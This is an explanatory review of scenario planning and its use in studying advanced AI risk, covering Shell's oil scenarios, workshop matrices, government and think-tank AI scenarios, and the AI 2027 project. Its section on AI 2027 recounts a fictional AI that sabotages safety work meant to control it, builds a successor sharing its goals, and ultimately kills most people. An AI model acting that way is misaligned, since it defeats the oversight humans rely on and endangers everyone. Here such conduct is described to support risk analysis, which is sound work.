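# Scenario planning and role-play in the study of advanced AI risk

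## What scenario planning is and why it is used for AI risk

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for an uncertain future. Planners work out several ways events could go, then ask what their organisation should do in each. The American strategist Herman Kahn developed its modern form in the 1950s to think about nuclear war, and the oil company Shell brought it into business around 1970. Over roughly the last decade, some researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have also adopted it, because past experience is a poor guide to what such a technology will do.

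### Scenarios, forecasts and risk scenarios

A scenario describes one plausible, though not necessarily likely, way the future could unfold. Writers on scenarios often complain that nobody agrees on what the word means. To test this, Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 published definitions and counted the words in them. They found considerable agreement that scenarios concern the future, deal with outside forces that the planners do not control, take the form of a story, must be possible and coherent, and come in sets whose members differ from one another. The last element implies that a single story is only part of a scenario exercise, but it also takes up the smallest share of the definitions, about a fifth of the vocabulary counted.

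A forecast gives a probability or a best estimate. A forecaster might put the chance that some government nationalises an AI company by 2035 at one in five, while a scenario writer supposes that the government has done it and works out how that happened and what the company's rivals do next. Pierre Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, drew on a decade of running Shell's scenario work to argue that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, which holds until the large shift that planners most need to anticipate. In the summer of 1981, for instance, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

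Safety engineers use "scenario" more narrowly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario as a chain of causal steps from a hazard, the source of danger, to a harm. For example, a criminal group might get hold of a model that can write working attack code and use it to take down a hospital network, causing patients to miss treatment. The engineer then estimates how likely the steps are and how bad the result would be. This follows Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk as what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

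A planning scenario need not end in harm, and planners often leave out its probability. Touzet and colleagues would object to this omission, since they hold that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions that trade a risk against a cost. Scenario planners disagree about whether to include probabilities, and Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, found the question still unresolved after decades of practice. Much seems to depend on what evidence could support an estimate. Experts can at least consult past attacks when estimating the four steps of the hospital attack, but it is hard to see what they could use to estimate how three governments will respond to one another over ten years.

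### From nuclear war to oil

Kahn worked at RAND, a research corporation that served the US Air Force. According to Bradfield, he thought military planning rested on wishful thinking. He wrote scenarios of an accidental nuclear war to look for alternatives to mass annihilation. Most of this work stayed secret until his book *On Thermonuclear War* came out in 1960. A year later he left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, where he turned to social and economic questions. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which gave one of the earliest definitions of a scenario: a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. The word came from the theatre by way of Hollywood, and Spaniol and Rowland repeat a story that Kahn liked it because it emphasized making up a story rather than forecasting.

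Two Shell planners took part in one of Kahn's exercises at the Hudson Institute in 1967, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archives. At the time, Shell used a six-year planning system based on the assumption that existing trends would continue. Wack first tried scenarios on France, where it was uncertain how much natural gas would come onto the market and whether the state would keep favouring French oil companies. Each uncertainty had two possible outcomes, which made four scenarios. Planners call such factors drivers because their different values distinguish the scenarios. The result disappointed Wack because combining obvious uncertainties produced obvious and conflicting advice.

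By September 1972 Wack's team had six scenarios to show Shell's top management, divided into two families. In the A family, oil ran short in 1975, when the companies and the producing countries were due to renegotiate prices. Its three scenarios differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody solved the problem. The B family assumed that there would somehow be enough energy. The crisis came two years earlier than the A family had assumed, after war broke out in the Middle East in October 1973 and Arab producers imposed an embargo. Wack reported that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had been acting on the scenarios, and *Ghost in a Shell* treats parts of the later legend about them as myth.

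Even so, the episode established the method's reputation. Consultants and business schools turned Shell's procedure into what the literature calls the "intuitive logics" school. In a typical workshop, a small group of experts lists the drivers, picks the two that seem most uncertain, combines them into four themes and writes a story for each. The group relies on discussion and judgement, where other schools use computer models, and judges rigour by plausibility. A rival American school extrapolates past trends and adjusts them with probabilities, while the French tradition, *la prospective*, gives more weight to the futures people would prefer.

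### Five criteria for a set of scenarios

Authors list different criteria for a good scenario. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses five common ones. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant and challenging, and the scenarios in a set should differ from one another. Shell's exercise shows what these criteria mean in practice, partly because its planners deliberately broke some of them.

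A plausible scenario is one that could happen, whether or not it is likely. In one of the B scenarios, demand for oil grew undisturbed until 1985, and the planners listed what that would require. Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once, though Shell's own staff gave each province about a 30% chance. (Five independent finds at those odds would happen about once in 400 tries.) Producing countries would have to pump as much as their customers wanted and leave the money in the bank while inflation reduced its value. And since no spare capacity would remain, there could be no war, no accident and no unexpected surge in demand. The planners called this the "three-miracles" scenario. They included it to show managers who assumed steady growth what that assumption depended on.

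A scenario is internally consistent when its parts do not contradict one another and no actor has to behave against its own interests for the plot to work. Wack's team sorted the oil exporters by the size of their reserves and how much revenue they could usefully spend at home, and concluded that no country had plenty of both. By the oil companies' logic, Saudi Arabia would have to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985. At that rate, the Saudi government would have earned far more than it could spend, so it had good reason to leave the oil in the ground.

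A relevant scenario bears on a decision its readers face. In 1973, Shell was building refineries and ordering tankers. Its planners by then regarded a disruption as certain, but they added two "phantom" scenarios in which it came five or fifteen years late, because a new facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. Managers could then work out how much they would regret preparing for a crisis that did not arrive. The scenarios were also challenging because they contradicted the belief, held by most of the company, that its job was to find more oil and expand the market for it.

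Shell's earlier attempts are most instructive in how they failed the criterion of difference. A 1971 set contained four scenarios: growth as usual, a tripling of the producing governments' tax take, a slow world economy, and a shift towards coal and nuclear power. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, but top management could not use them. All four assumed that the producers would take more tax after 1975, and they largely described the same world with different numbers. The two families of scenarios from 1972 differed on a single question, whether there would be enough oil, and the answer changed what Shell ought to build.

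The criteria are in tension. A story that everyone finds plausible rarely challenges anyone, and Bradfield cites warnings that too much emphasis on consistency produces small variations on the status quo. He also quotes Kahn and Wiener's remark that history is full of sequences of events that a person who knew no history would refuse to believe. People judge plausibility by what they have already seen happen, which works poorly for a technology without close precedent.

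### Complexity and deep uncertainty

Suppose that one country bans the export of its best AI chips to a rival. Laboratories in the rival country look for ways to train models with fewer chips and stop publishing what they find. The leading laboratory in the first country can no longer tell how far behind its competitors are, and it stops publishing too because it fears theft. The first country then holds an election in which voters and candidates know little about what either side can do, so a rumour of a breakthrough abroad helps a candidate who promises a stricter ban. If she wins, she tightens the ban and laboratories become more secretive. If the rumour were instead that the ban had hurt only domestic chipmakers, her opponent might win and lift it.

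Complexity here means that many parts affect one another, so nobody can work out the outcome by examining each part separately. A semiconductor expert, a specialist in corporate secrecy and a pollster could each be right about their own subject, but their three answers together would still not show what happens.

Deep uncertainty is a separate difficulty. It arises when people do not know, or do not agree on, the probabilities, the relevant factors or how these factors interact. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. A die roll is uncertain but not deeply so, because everyone agrees on the six possible results and their odds. In the example, there have been too few comparable bans to calculate how often laboratories fall silent. One analyst expects the ban to slow the rival and another expects it to push the rival into building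 its own chip industry, so they disagree about the direction of the effect as well as its size. A third leaves out the election. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree over whether slowing the rival is worth losing the trust that a later treaty would need.

### Why AI researchers turned to scenarios

Advanced AI combines both problems. Touzet and colleagues point out that there is little historical data, that outside researchers cannot see much of what companies know, and that developers train their systems without a blueprint of the internal logic, so good behaviour in a laboratory test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to foresee AI with broadly human-level abilities, warns that the uncertainty may not be resolved before governments have to make major decisions. It therefore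 recommends preparing for a range of futures, including inconvenient ones, because plans made for hard cases often work in easier ones. It still supports conditional forecasts, in which a scenario sets a condition, such as a fall in investment or an agreement between two states, and a forecaster estimates how much the timeline would change.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) reaches a similar view from emergency planning. It reports that crises of the same type differ from each other about as much as crises of different types do. If so, a planner learns little from a label such as "AI-assisted cyberattack" without the specific circumstances, which a scenario supplies. The paper also argues that governments underuse the AI scenarios they already have because nobody converts them into a list of what the state must be able to do, which is much the same problem Wack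 had at Shell.

People have always produced plenty of visions of the future of AI, and *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024, written around 2019) reviews how they do it. Fiction is the most imaginative source and reaches the most people, but its writers have to entertain, they tend to depict AI as robots, and nobody holds them to account for misleading the public. Books by economists, philosophers or computer scientists examine one side of the subject in depth. However, their predictions tend to fare poorly, and when experts contradict one another, readers may conclude that nothing can be known. Surveys of experts record what respondents believe but not why, and the respondents could all be wrong in the same way. Measured trends in computing power or test performance are harder to dispute, but they can change or stop, and feedback between the technology and its users makes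 this more likely.

In participatory exercises, experts and other affected people work through possible futures together, which can combine their separate kinds of knowledge. These exercises take a lot of time, and the result depends heavily on who takes part and how well the facilitator runs the session. When writing, Avin knew of no such exercises on the long-term future of AI.

Avin's larger worry was that debate about AI swings between extremes and hardly looks at the large space between them, a pattern he calls "the half pipe of doom", borrowing a phrase from the biologist Drew Endy. The extremes range from superintelligent machines that cure every disease and abolish ageing to robot armies controlled by a ruthless few, or a superintelligence that makes the planet uninhabitable. Many of the decisions that governments and companies face, including the chip ban, lie between these extremes.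 Avin proposed a more balanced mix of methods, especially more realistic role-play. He was not a neutral judge of this remedy. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) recounts that he had been trying out an AI role-play, the forerunner of the game Intelligence Rising, since 2017. But the gap he described was real, and the same paper still describes foresight work on catastrophic AI risk as limited.

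A few scenarios can cover only a small part of the space between the extremes. A scenario workshop usually produces three to five, and Wack later thought that even Shell's six had been far too many. Twenty drivers would be a modest list for a subject that includes technology, companies and states, but with two possible values each, they allow 1,048,576 combinations, even before considering the order of events.

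Researchers have responded to this mismatch in four ways. Some use a few contrasting scenarios and look for plans that work in all of them. Some write one scenario in great detail, so that readers can follow and dispute every step. Others try to cover the full range of possibilities, either by linking dozens of small scenarios into a network or by listing every combination of drivers and removing the inconsistent ones. Others have people play the roles of the main governments and companies, and the players' decisions determine what happens.

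## The case for a few contrasting scenarios

Most scenario exercises deliberately use only a few scenarios. The usual workshop technique, the two-by-two matrix, crosses two drivers to produce four stories. The British government teaches it to officials who have never done such work, and the government's instructions show how much a group decides in one afternoon.

### From ten drivers to four stories

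The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, explains twelve planning tools in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024). A worksheet for facilitators gives a timetable for the scenario workshop. A health ministry that had to decide how far to rely on AI systems from foreign companies could follow this timetable.

In a session before the workshop, participants place drivers on a chart of importance against uncertainty. They bring those that score high on both, ideally at least ten, to the workshop. The ministry's list might include the speed of AI progress, the price of computing power, patients' trust, the supply of nurses, and whether foreign companies will keep selling access to their best systems.

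Groups of four to eight people then turn each driver into a line between two opposite outcomes, such as open and closed foreign supply. They sort the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, and everyone votes for the most important line in each. Sorting makes the two axes less likely to measure nearly the same thing, but it also prevents the matrix from pairing two technological drivers. In the ministry's case, the axes might be the speed of progress and the openness of supply.

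Crossing the two lines gives four futures, and the groups spend 15 minutes on each, noting how work, politics or the economy would differ from today. AI improves quickly in two of the ministry's futures, but in one foreign companies sell it freely, and in the other the best diagnostic systems stay in the countries that built them. Participants name the futures, and GO-Science advises against saving the pleasant names for the ones they prefer. The session ends after three hours and twenty minutes, and someone writes up the notes as stories.

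The ministry can now test its policies against the four futures. A ten-year contract with a single foreign supplier would save money if supply stayed open but leave hospitals without a supplier if it closed. Training staff to check several companies' systems and switch between them would cost some money but help in all four futures, which is what planners mean by a robust policy. GO-Science suggests ten to twenty participants and several weeks for the full process, or a single day if the team uses existing scenarios.

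Planners also choose signposts, observable events that indicate which future is approaching. The ministry might watch for new export rules on medical software. appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German project, publicly tracks signposts for the speed of AI progress over the next 36 months. AI tools collect the news, and the institute's experts review what it implies for three projections.

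### Why the set stays small

Ten drivers with two possible values each allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, so four stories cover 0.4% of them. This is easy to miss because every possible future falls into one of the matrix's four cells, but each cell contains 256 combinations. The writer of each story picks one of the 256, perhaps without noticing, when she decides whether patients trust the machines and what computing power costs. The matrix also uses only one of the 45 possible pairs of drivers, the pair chosen by vote.

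The 0.4% figure overstates the loss, because some of the 1,024 configurations contradict themselves and many differ from a neighbour only in ways that would not change any decision. But nobody in the workshop has checked which ones those are. Describing all of them at 15 minutes each would take 256 hours, or more than six working weeks.

Besides having limited time, the group has to agree, and a vote favours drivers that most people in the room already take seriously, so a danger that worries only one specialist will rarely win. The reader's memory is also a limit, since a minister can probably keep only four or five named futures in mind during an argument.

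Computer scientists have begun to use language models to write scenarios in less time. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 papers from 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Twenty generated their scenarios in workshops, and two had language models write them. One of those two produced a large number of scenarios to examine a policy under the European Union's AI Act. Writing scenarios faster does not make it easier for people to agree on them or remember them.

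Most of the 59 papers presented several futures, but Barnett and colleagues did not count how many each paper produced or grade how well it documented its choices. The number may matter less in this field, where the most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what users and other affected people need. Only ten papers aimed mainly to anticipate threats. A researcher can learn a lot from one scenario about what older people expect from a talking health assistant, but a government preparing for advanced AI has a harder task because it needs to know what its few scenarios have left out.

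### Nine drivers and ten endings

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the set of scenarios small without starting from only two drivers. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that has also published a long account of the method. The team built the scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. It first listed 25 drivers that could change major decisions, such as where billions in AI investment go. It then kept nine and defined each as either holding or not holding in a given future.

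| Driver | Holds if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably complete well-defined office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI agents could speed up AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work |
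| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model that took more than 10²⁷ operations to train |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched very large projects to outpace each other |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful models |

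Cutting the list from 25 such drivers to nine reduced the number of possible combinations from about 33.6 million to 512. This was by far the team's largest cut, and the team made it before comparing any futures. It wanted the nine drivers to be as causally independent as possible, so it set aside drivers that act mainly through others, such as a public backlash, a global recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan. It also set aside some that mainly follow from others, such as job losses.

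Next, the team looked for pairs and triplets of values that it could rule out. Some of its rules are close to logic. If one developer leads everyone by at least a year, and the best American company leads the best Chinese one by less than a year, then that company cannot be the front-runner. Since the team assumed that American companies are ahead, the only candidate left is an international project, which would require an agreement between states. It therefore discarded the combination wherever no such agreement existed. (At one point the account defines the narrow lead as a lead of *at least* a year, which looks like a slip.)

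Other rules depend on a theory of how governments behave. The team ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that states would not make AI a top security priority until it accelerated its own development. Applying this rule to all 512 combinations removes a quarter of them. The reasoning may be right, but a government could also start a race because it expects AI research to be automated or fears that a rival is close to automating it.

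The team also made at least one purely editorial cut, leaving out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It did not consider these futures unlikely, but it judged misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. As a result, a European official deciding whether to support open models has no scenario in which the most powerful ones are freely available and turn out to be safe.

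The team then grouped the surviving combinations into storylines. For each storyline, it asked whether changing one more driver would alter what a policymaker ought to do. If not, it merged the variant into another story. From the start, it aimed for about ten storylines to avoid overwhelming readers. Twenty outside experts, none of them directly from industry, commented on the drafts, and their comments sometimes changed the structure. The arms-race story originally led to acute conflict. After some feedback that the rivals might instead act cautiously and settle into a long standoff, the team included both endings.

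*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, developers run out of good training data and AI becomes useful but narrow. In Big AI, a few companies sell capable agents and tighten their control of the market. Diplomacy includes a major incident that slows development, Arms Race follows the American and Chinese projects, and Take-off describes AI that improves itself to superhuman levels. The team considered attaching likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it. It also left out most day-to-day disruption and the effects on particular industries.

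Özcan and colleagues placed the five scenarios on two axes to help readers navigate them: how fast AI progresses, and whether its development is in few hands or many. The process had begun with 25 drivers but ended with something much like a two-by-two matrix. The team concedes that the axes are not precisely defined and that the scenarios' positions on them are approximate.

### Votes and single drivers

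GO-Science also used more than two drivers, but let experts vote on the combinations. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, based on work done in 2023 and published in 2025, had five: AI's capability, who owns it and has access to it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each driver gave 32 combinations. The project team tested every outcome against every other and eliminated the implausible and incoherent combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative, leaving out eight that had passed the same test and could still have been used for planning.

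An update, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), separates job displacement from adoption, which makes six drivers, and scores each from one to five. AI progress slows in the scenarios Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. GO-Science added Augmented Growth, in which labour markets adapt and the economy booms, to give a better balance of risks and opportunities. It gives no likelihoods for the five scenarios, and assumes in each that the British government does nothing, so that departments can test their own policies against them.

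The most consequential omission from the five scenarios is probably a world in which AI is very capable but not widely used. The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI spreads faster. GO-Science acknowledges that costs, laws or public distrust could keep adoption low even if AI were very capable, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs.

*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) workshop from December 2025 that used only two scenarios. In both, AI becomes technically able to do most cognitive and physical work by the early 2030s. In "baseline diffusion", licensing rules, job protection and public resistance slow its spread, while in "runaway diffusion" very little slows it. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups and worked out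 what would happen, first if policy stayed the same and then if governments responded.

Because the two futures share the same technology, participants could attribute most of the difference between them to adoption. However, neither future includes AI that falls short of expectations. One recommendation was to make social insurance depend less on having a job. This may suit both futures, since many workers lose their jobs in both, but the workshop did not test it against a world like Plateau, so there is no evidence from the workshop that it would suit one.

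*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) did roughly the reverse and varied only the technology. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who later helped organise the IMF workshop, began with a disagreement over whether there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks the human brain can perform. If there is no limit, workers can keep moving to harder tasks as machines take over the easier ones, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. If there is a limit, machines may eventually reach it and become artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do any intellectual task a person can. This gave Korinek three scenarios: business as usual, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within five.

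Korinek estimated that each of the three scenarios had a probability above 10%, which he considered enough for policymakers to take it seriously. No group voted on the scenarios. His estimate is much less demanding than a forecast, since the three minimums add up to only 30%. In an economic model, wages rise at first in all three scenarios, then collapse in the two AGI scenarios as machines become able to replace scarce labour. Korinek warned that the model leaves out much that could delay this, including regulation, shortages of chips and a preference for human judges or priests. The model also leaves out rivalry between states. Korinek suggested several signposts, including test results, investment in AI, adoption by businesses, and eventually productivity and employment figures.

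Korinek has revised the scenarios but kept the same number of them. By October 2024, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) had moved the fastest case to three to five years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) dropped the arrival dates and described modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by then.

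### What a few stories can do

Counting configurations treats a set of scenarios as a sample of possible futures. Defenders of using only a few scenarios can reply that scenarios are meant to change how people think, and that a thousand of them wouldn't change anyone's mind. In *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies, researchers and civil society, argues that scenarios give people a shared, concrete future to discuss when they might otherwise argue about abstract probabilities.

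Partnership on AI tried contrasting scenarios in 2026, using two futures. According to its *Planning for More Than One Future*, many participants became uneasy because the solutions they were discussing might not match the disruption in the "Fast" future. People can agree for years that rapid automation is possible without noticing that their own proposals assume it won't happen. One vivid story may be enough to show them. The evidence is thin, though, since the organisers reported the effect themselves, and unease in a workshop may not change later decisions.

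A better argument for small sets is that a decision has far fewer options than there are possible futures. The health ministry has perhaps three realistic options for its contract. It needs one future for each way the choice could go badly wrong, and many of the 1,024 configurations would lead it to the same choice. The Centre for Future Generations merged its storylines by testing whether they would lead to different choices. On this view, a small set should be judged by whether any missing future would have changed the decision, which the percentage of configurations covered does not measure.

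Small sets also help people work together. GO-Science wants its five scenarios to serve as a common baseline across the British government. If the health and transport departments test their plans against the same futures, they can compare the results and notice where one plan depends on another. GO-Science also believes that futures projects work more by involving decision-makers than by giving them a report, although it admits that such effects are hard to prove. A small set makes that involvement easier, because senior officials might spend an afternoon on four futures but won't have time to discuss 512 combinations.

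### Familiar futures and missing interactions

The case for using a few scenarios depends on choosing the right ones, and critics suspect that groups choose what they already know. Even FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a guide to the technique, warns that it "tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present".

The AI scenarios give some support to this. In one ending of Plateau, AI shares crash after a disappointing training run in 2027. In Slow Burn, the market corrects in 2028. In the IMF's baseline, investors lose confidence in 2027. Three separate projects thus paired slower progress with a financial setback at nearly the same date, and the Centre for Future Generations compares its version to the dot-com bust. All three could be right, but they offer little help with a future in which progress slows and investment continues, perhaps because governments fund it. The scenarios overlap on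 open models too. In both Open Frontier and the Centre's scenarios, powerful open-weight models bring widespread misuse.

Agreement between the projects would count for more if they were independent. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, commented on the Centre for Future Generations' drafts and spoke at the IMF workshop. He also wrote *AI National Security Scenarios* with da Mota, reporting on a workshop that his organisation held with the Canadian government. The Windfall Trust helped develop the IMF's two scenarios and took on the task of expanding the Partnership on AI's two futures. This overlap is not improper, since few people work on the subject, but the people involved probably share many assumptions. In the computing papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, by contrast, people without professional expertise helped to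 write or evaluate the scenarios in 64% of cases.

Familiar futures also go out of date. In the Plateau scenario, AI models in 2026 still struggle with basic reasoning tasks. By June 2026, GO-Science was reporting that the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time had grown from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The slow end of the range had moved up in little more than a year, and even GO-Science's lowest capability score for 2030 describes systems substantially better than those of 2026.

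The other main criticism is that a small set of scenarios loses the interactions between drivers. With ten drivers, a two-by-two shows how one pair combines and leaves the other 44 pairs to whoever writes the scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations used more than two drivers, but chose them to be independent. Its reasons for setting other drivers aside amount to a list of interactions: a public backlash makes a safety agreement more likely, weak security lets thieves spread powerful models, and a crisis over Taiwan could cause a recession, slow training and intensify the arms race.

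Small sets also make it hard to tell which driver matters. AI progress continues in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but the two scenarios differ in access to AI, international cooperation and job displacement. If a tax policy works in one and fails in the other, officials cannot tell from the scores alone which difference was responsible. Separating the effects of six drivers statistically would take at least seven scenarios even if the drivers do not interact, and at least 22 if every pair might. GO-Science has five. Officials can also ask *why* the policy failed, but their answer will then rest on their own judgement about the causal links.

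A well-written story can show some of the interactions that a table of drivers cannot, because each event changes what the next actor does. In Decentralised Mayhem, the other ending of Plateau, a leading company makes a breakthrough and rivals hire away its researchers. A competitor builds a similar model and releases its weights with safeguards. Governments decline to intervene because open models are helping them run public services cheaply. A research group then breaks the safeguards, criminals automate their attacks, and the US, the EU and China ban the release of such models. Small businesses then pay AI companies for protection.

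But ten endings leave little room to explain each link. The governments' refusal to act takes up only a few sentences, so a reader who doubts it has hardly anything to examine. Judging whether the governments would still refuse if their own security agencies had seen the model's test results takes more detail than a set of ten can include. This is one reason projects such as AI 2027 have put most of their effort into a single sequence of events.

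## The case for one detailed scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the leading example of a single, highly detailed AI scenario. It begins in mid-2025, covers 2027 almost month by month, and then splits into two endings. Its five authors presented it as their best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive. Four belong to the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit whose director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. The fifth, the blogger Scott Alexander, volunteered to rewrite the others' drafts in a livelier style.

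### From the first agents to two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain builds AI systems that are especially good at AI research, and by early 2026 AI software is advancing about 1.5 times as fast with their help as it would with humans alone. In early 2027, when these systems can do nearly all of the company's coding, China steals the best one and closes most of the gap. By September OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, but staff find signs that it is sabotaging the work meant to keep it under control. An employee quits and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of people from the company and the government then votes on whether to slow down.

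In the "race" ending, Agent-4 designs a successor that shares its goals. Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AIs, robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer way of building AI. The new method happens to work, though the company has had little time to check it.

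The team started in early 2024, more than a year before publication. It wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped everything and started again. Some of the content came from measured trends. For example, Romeo Dean forecast the growth of computing power early on, and the team used those numbers directly in the story. Other content was closer to guesswork. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland recalled that nobody knew what goals Agent-4 would have, so the team listed several hypotheses and used the one it found most likely, which he remembered giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

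The authors also ran tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs and talk through an unfolding crisis. The scenario's front page mentions about 25 exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. AI Futures Project's *About Us* mentions "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of participants, and hundreds of reviewers. These figures are compatible but imprecise for a project that advertises its precision. The organisation had run the exercise more than 30 times.

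### Testing a policy one step at a time

A reader who disagrees with a detailed scenario can point to the step that seems wrong. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, turns this into a test for policies. Anyone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether any government or company could do better for itself by acting differently.

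One example is the proposal to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. In a scenario where AI can do all office work, the displaced workers might move into manual jobs. The writer then has to say how many of those jobs exist, and how long automated researchers will need to build robots that can do them too. According to the post, retraining fails at that step because the new technology can also do the jobs that people are supposed to retrain for.

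Another proposal is legal liability, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. By the autumn of 2027 in the story, OpenBrain is unsure whether it can trust Agent-4, and DeepCent is two months behind. A liability law may have kept some risky products off the market by then, but it would do little to help OpenBrain choose between losing control of its AI and losing the race. Someone who mainly fears criminals misusing AI could still favour liability, because courts would still be there to enforce it in that future. The two sides would then disagree about which future is more likely, a question that is easier to make progress on than whether liability is good in general.

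The best evidence for the method is that it changed the AI 2027 team's own plans. In a draft of their next scenario, the US and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI that could replace its best programmers. The team then realised that neither country could verify the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and moved it up their list of real policy priorities. The team had run into a similar problem with the slowdown ending of AI 2027. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to write a good outcome in which making AI safe took much longer than two or three months, but could not find believable geopolitics to go with it.

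A health ministry might learn from a two-by-two matrix that foreign companies could stop selling it AI systems. Scenario scrutiny would require its planners to specify which supplier cuts off access, what the contract allows, and how many weeks the hospitals need to switch. They may find that the backup supplier depends on the same chips. The post treats failing to write such a scenario as a serious warning about a policy, but succeeding shows only that the policy could work in one possible world.

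The question about each actor's interests can also mislead. A commenter on the post objected that governments often act on pride or whim, citing American tariffs and export controls. The post's method allows for this as long as the writer gives the reason explicitly. But a writer who expects leaders to behave sensibly may never notice that a reason is missing.

Detail also attracts readers. AI 2027 got more attention than most government scenario reports can expect. According to Lifland, the attention was around the 90th percentile of what the team had expected, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

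### Why a convincing story is unlikely

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. A reader who examines the steps one at a time will probably accept all ten. But the chance that the whole scenario comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An eleventh step at the same odds would bring it below 9%.

Adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable, but often makes it seem more likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but most people rated it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, because they judged how well each option fitted the description.

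The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this objection in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, soon after publication. He assumed that the race ending needed eight separate, independent developments and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. Together they have a probability of 0.05⁸, or about four in 100 billion. Marcus concluded that the story was a thriller made to look like science.

Marcus's arithmetic depends heavily on the assumption that the developments are independent, which he adopted for simplicity. In the story, an AI that can do all coding makes it much more likely that an AI will soon do all research, and a close race makes it more likely that a company will ignore warning signs. If the first development has the same pessimistic 5% chance that Marcus gave it, and each of the other seven has an 80% chance given those before it, the total is about 1%. That is still low, as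 is 11%, but it is about 270 million times his figure.

Whether the low probability of the full scenario matters depends on what the reader wants to conclude from it. If a policy is worth having once the first three of ten steps happen, the case for it doesn't depend on the other seven. At 80% each, the chance that all three happen is 51%. The ending is also more likely than the particular path to it, since other paths could lead there. Lifland thinks that once people have let misaligned AIs (AIs with goals their developers did not intend) run everything, humans have lost control whatever happens next, and the biological weapon is just one way the story could end. He puts the chance that such AIs would kill everyone below 50%. The danger is that readers plan for the whole story, including the parts its writers consider unlikely. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners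 are more likely to cling to a first estimate when they work from a single scenario. The AI Futures Project agrees that this is perhaps the biggest risk of writing one, and recommends policies that would also work in many other scenarios.

The main reply from Lifland and his co-authors is that they never expected the details to come true. Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They chose what they thought most likely for the most important matters, such as the speed of progress, whether the AIs would be misaligned and how far the government would step in. They then had to fill in specifics they knew were improbable, because any future that actually happens is full of improbable specifics.

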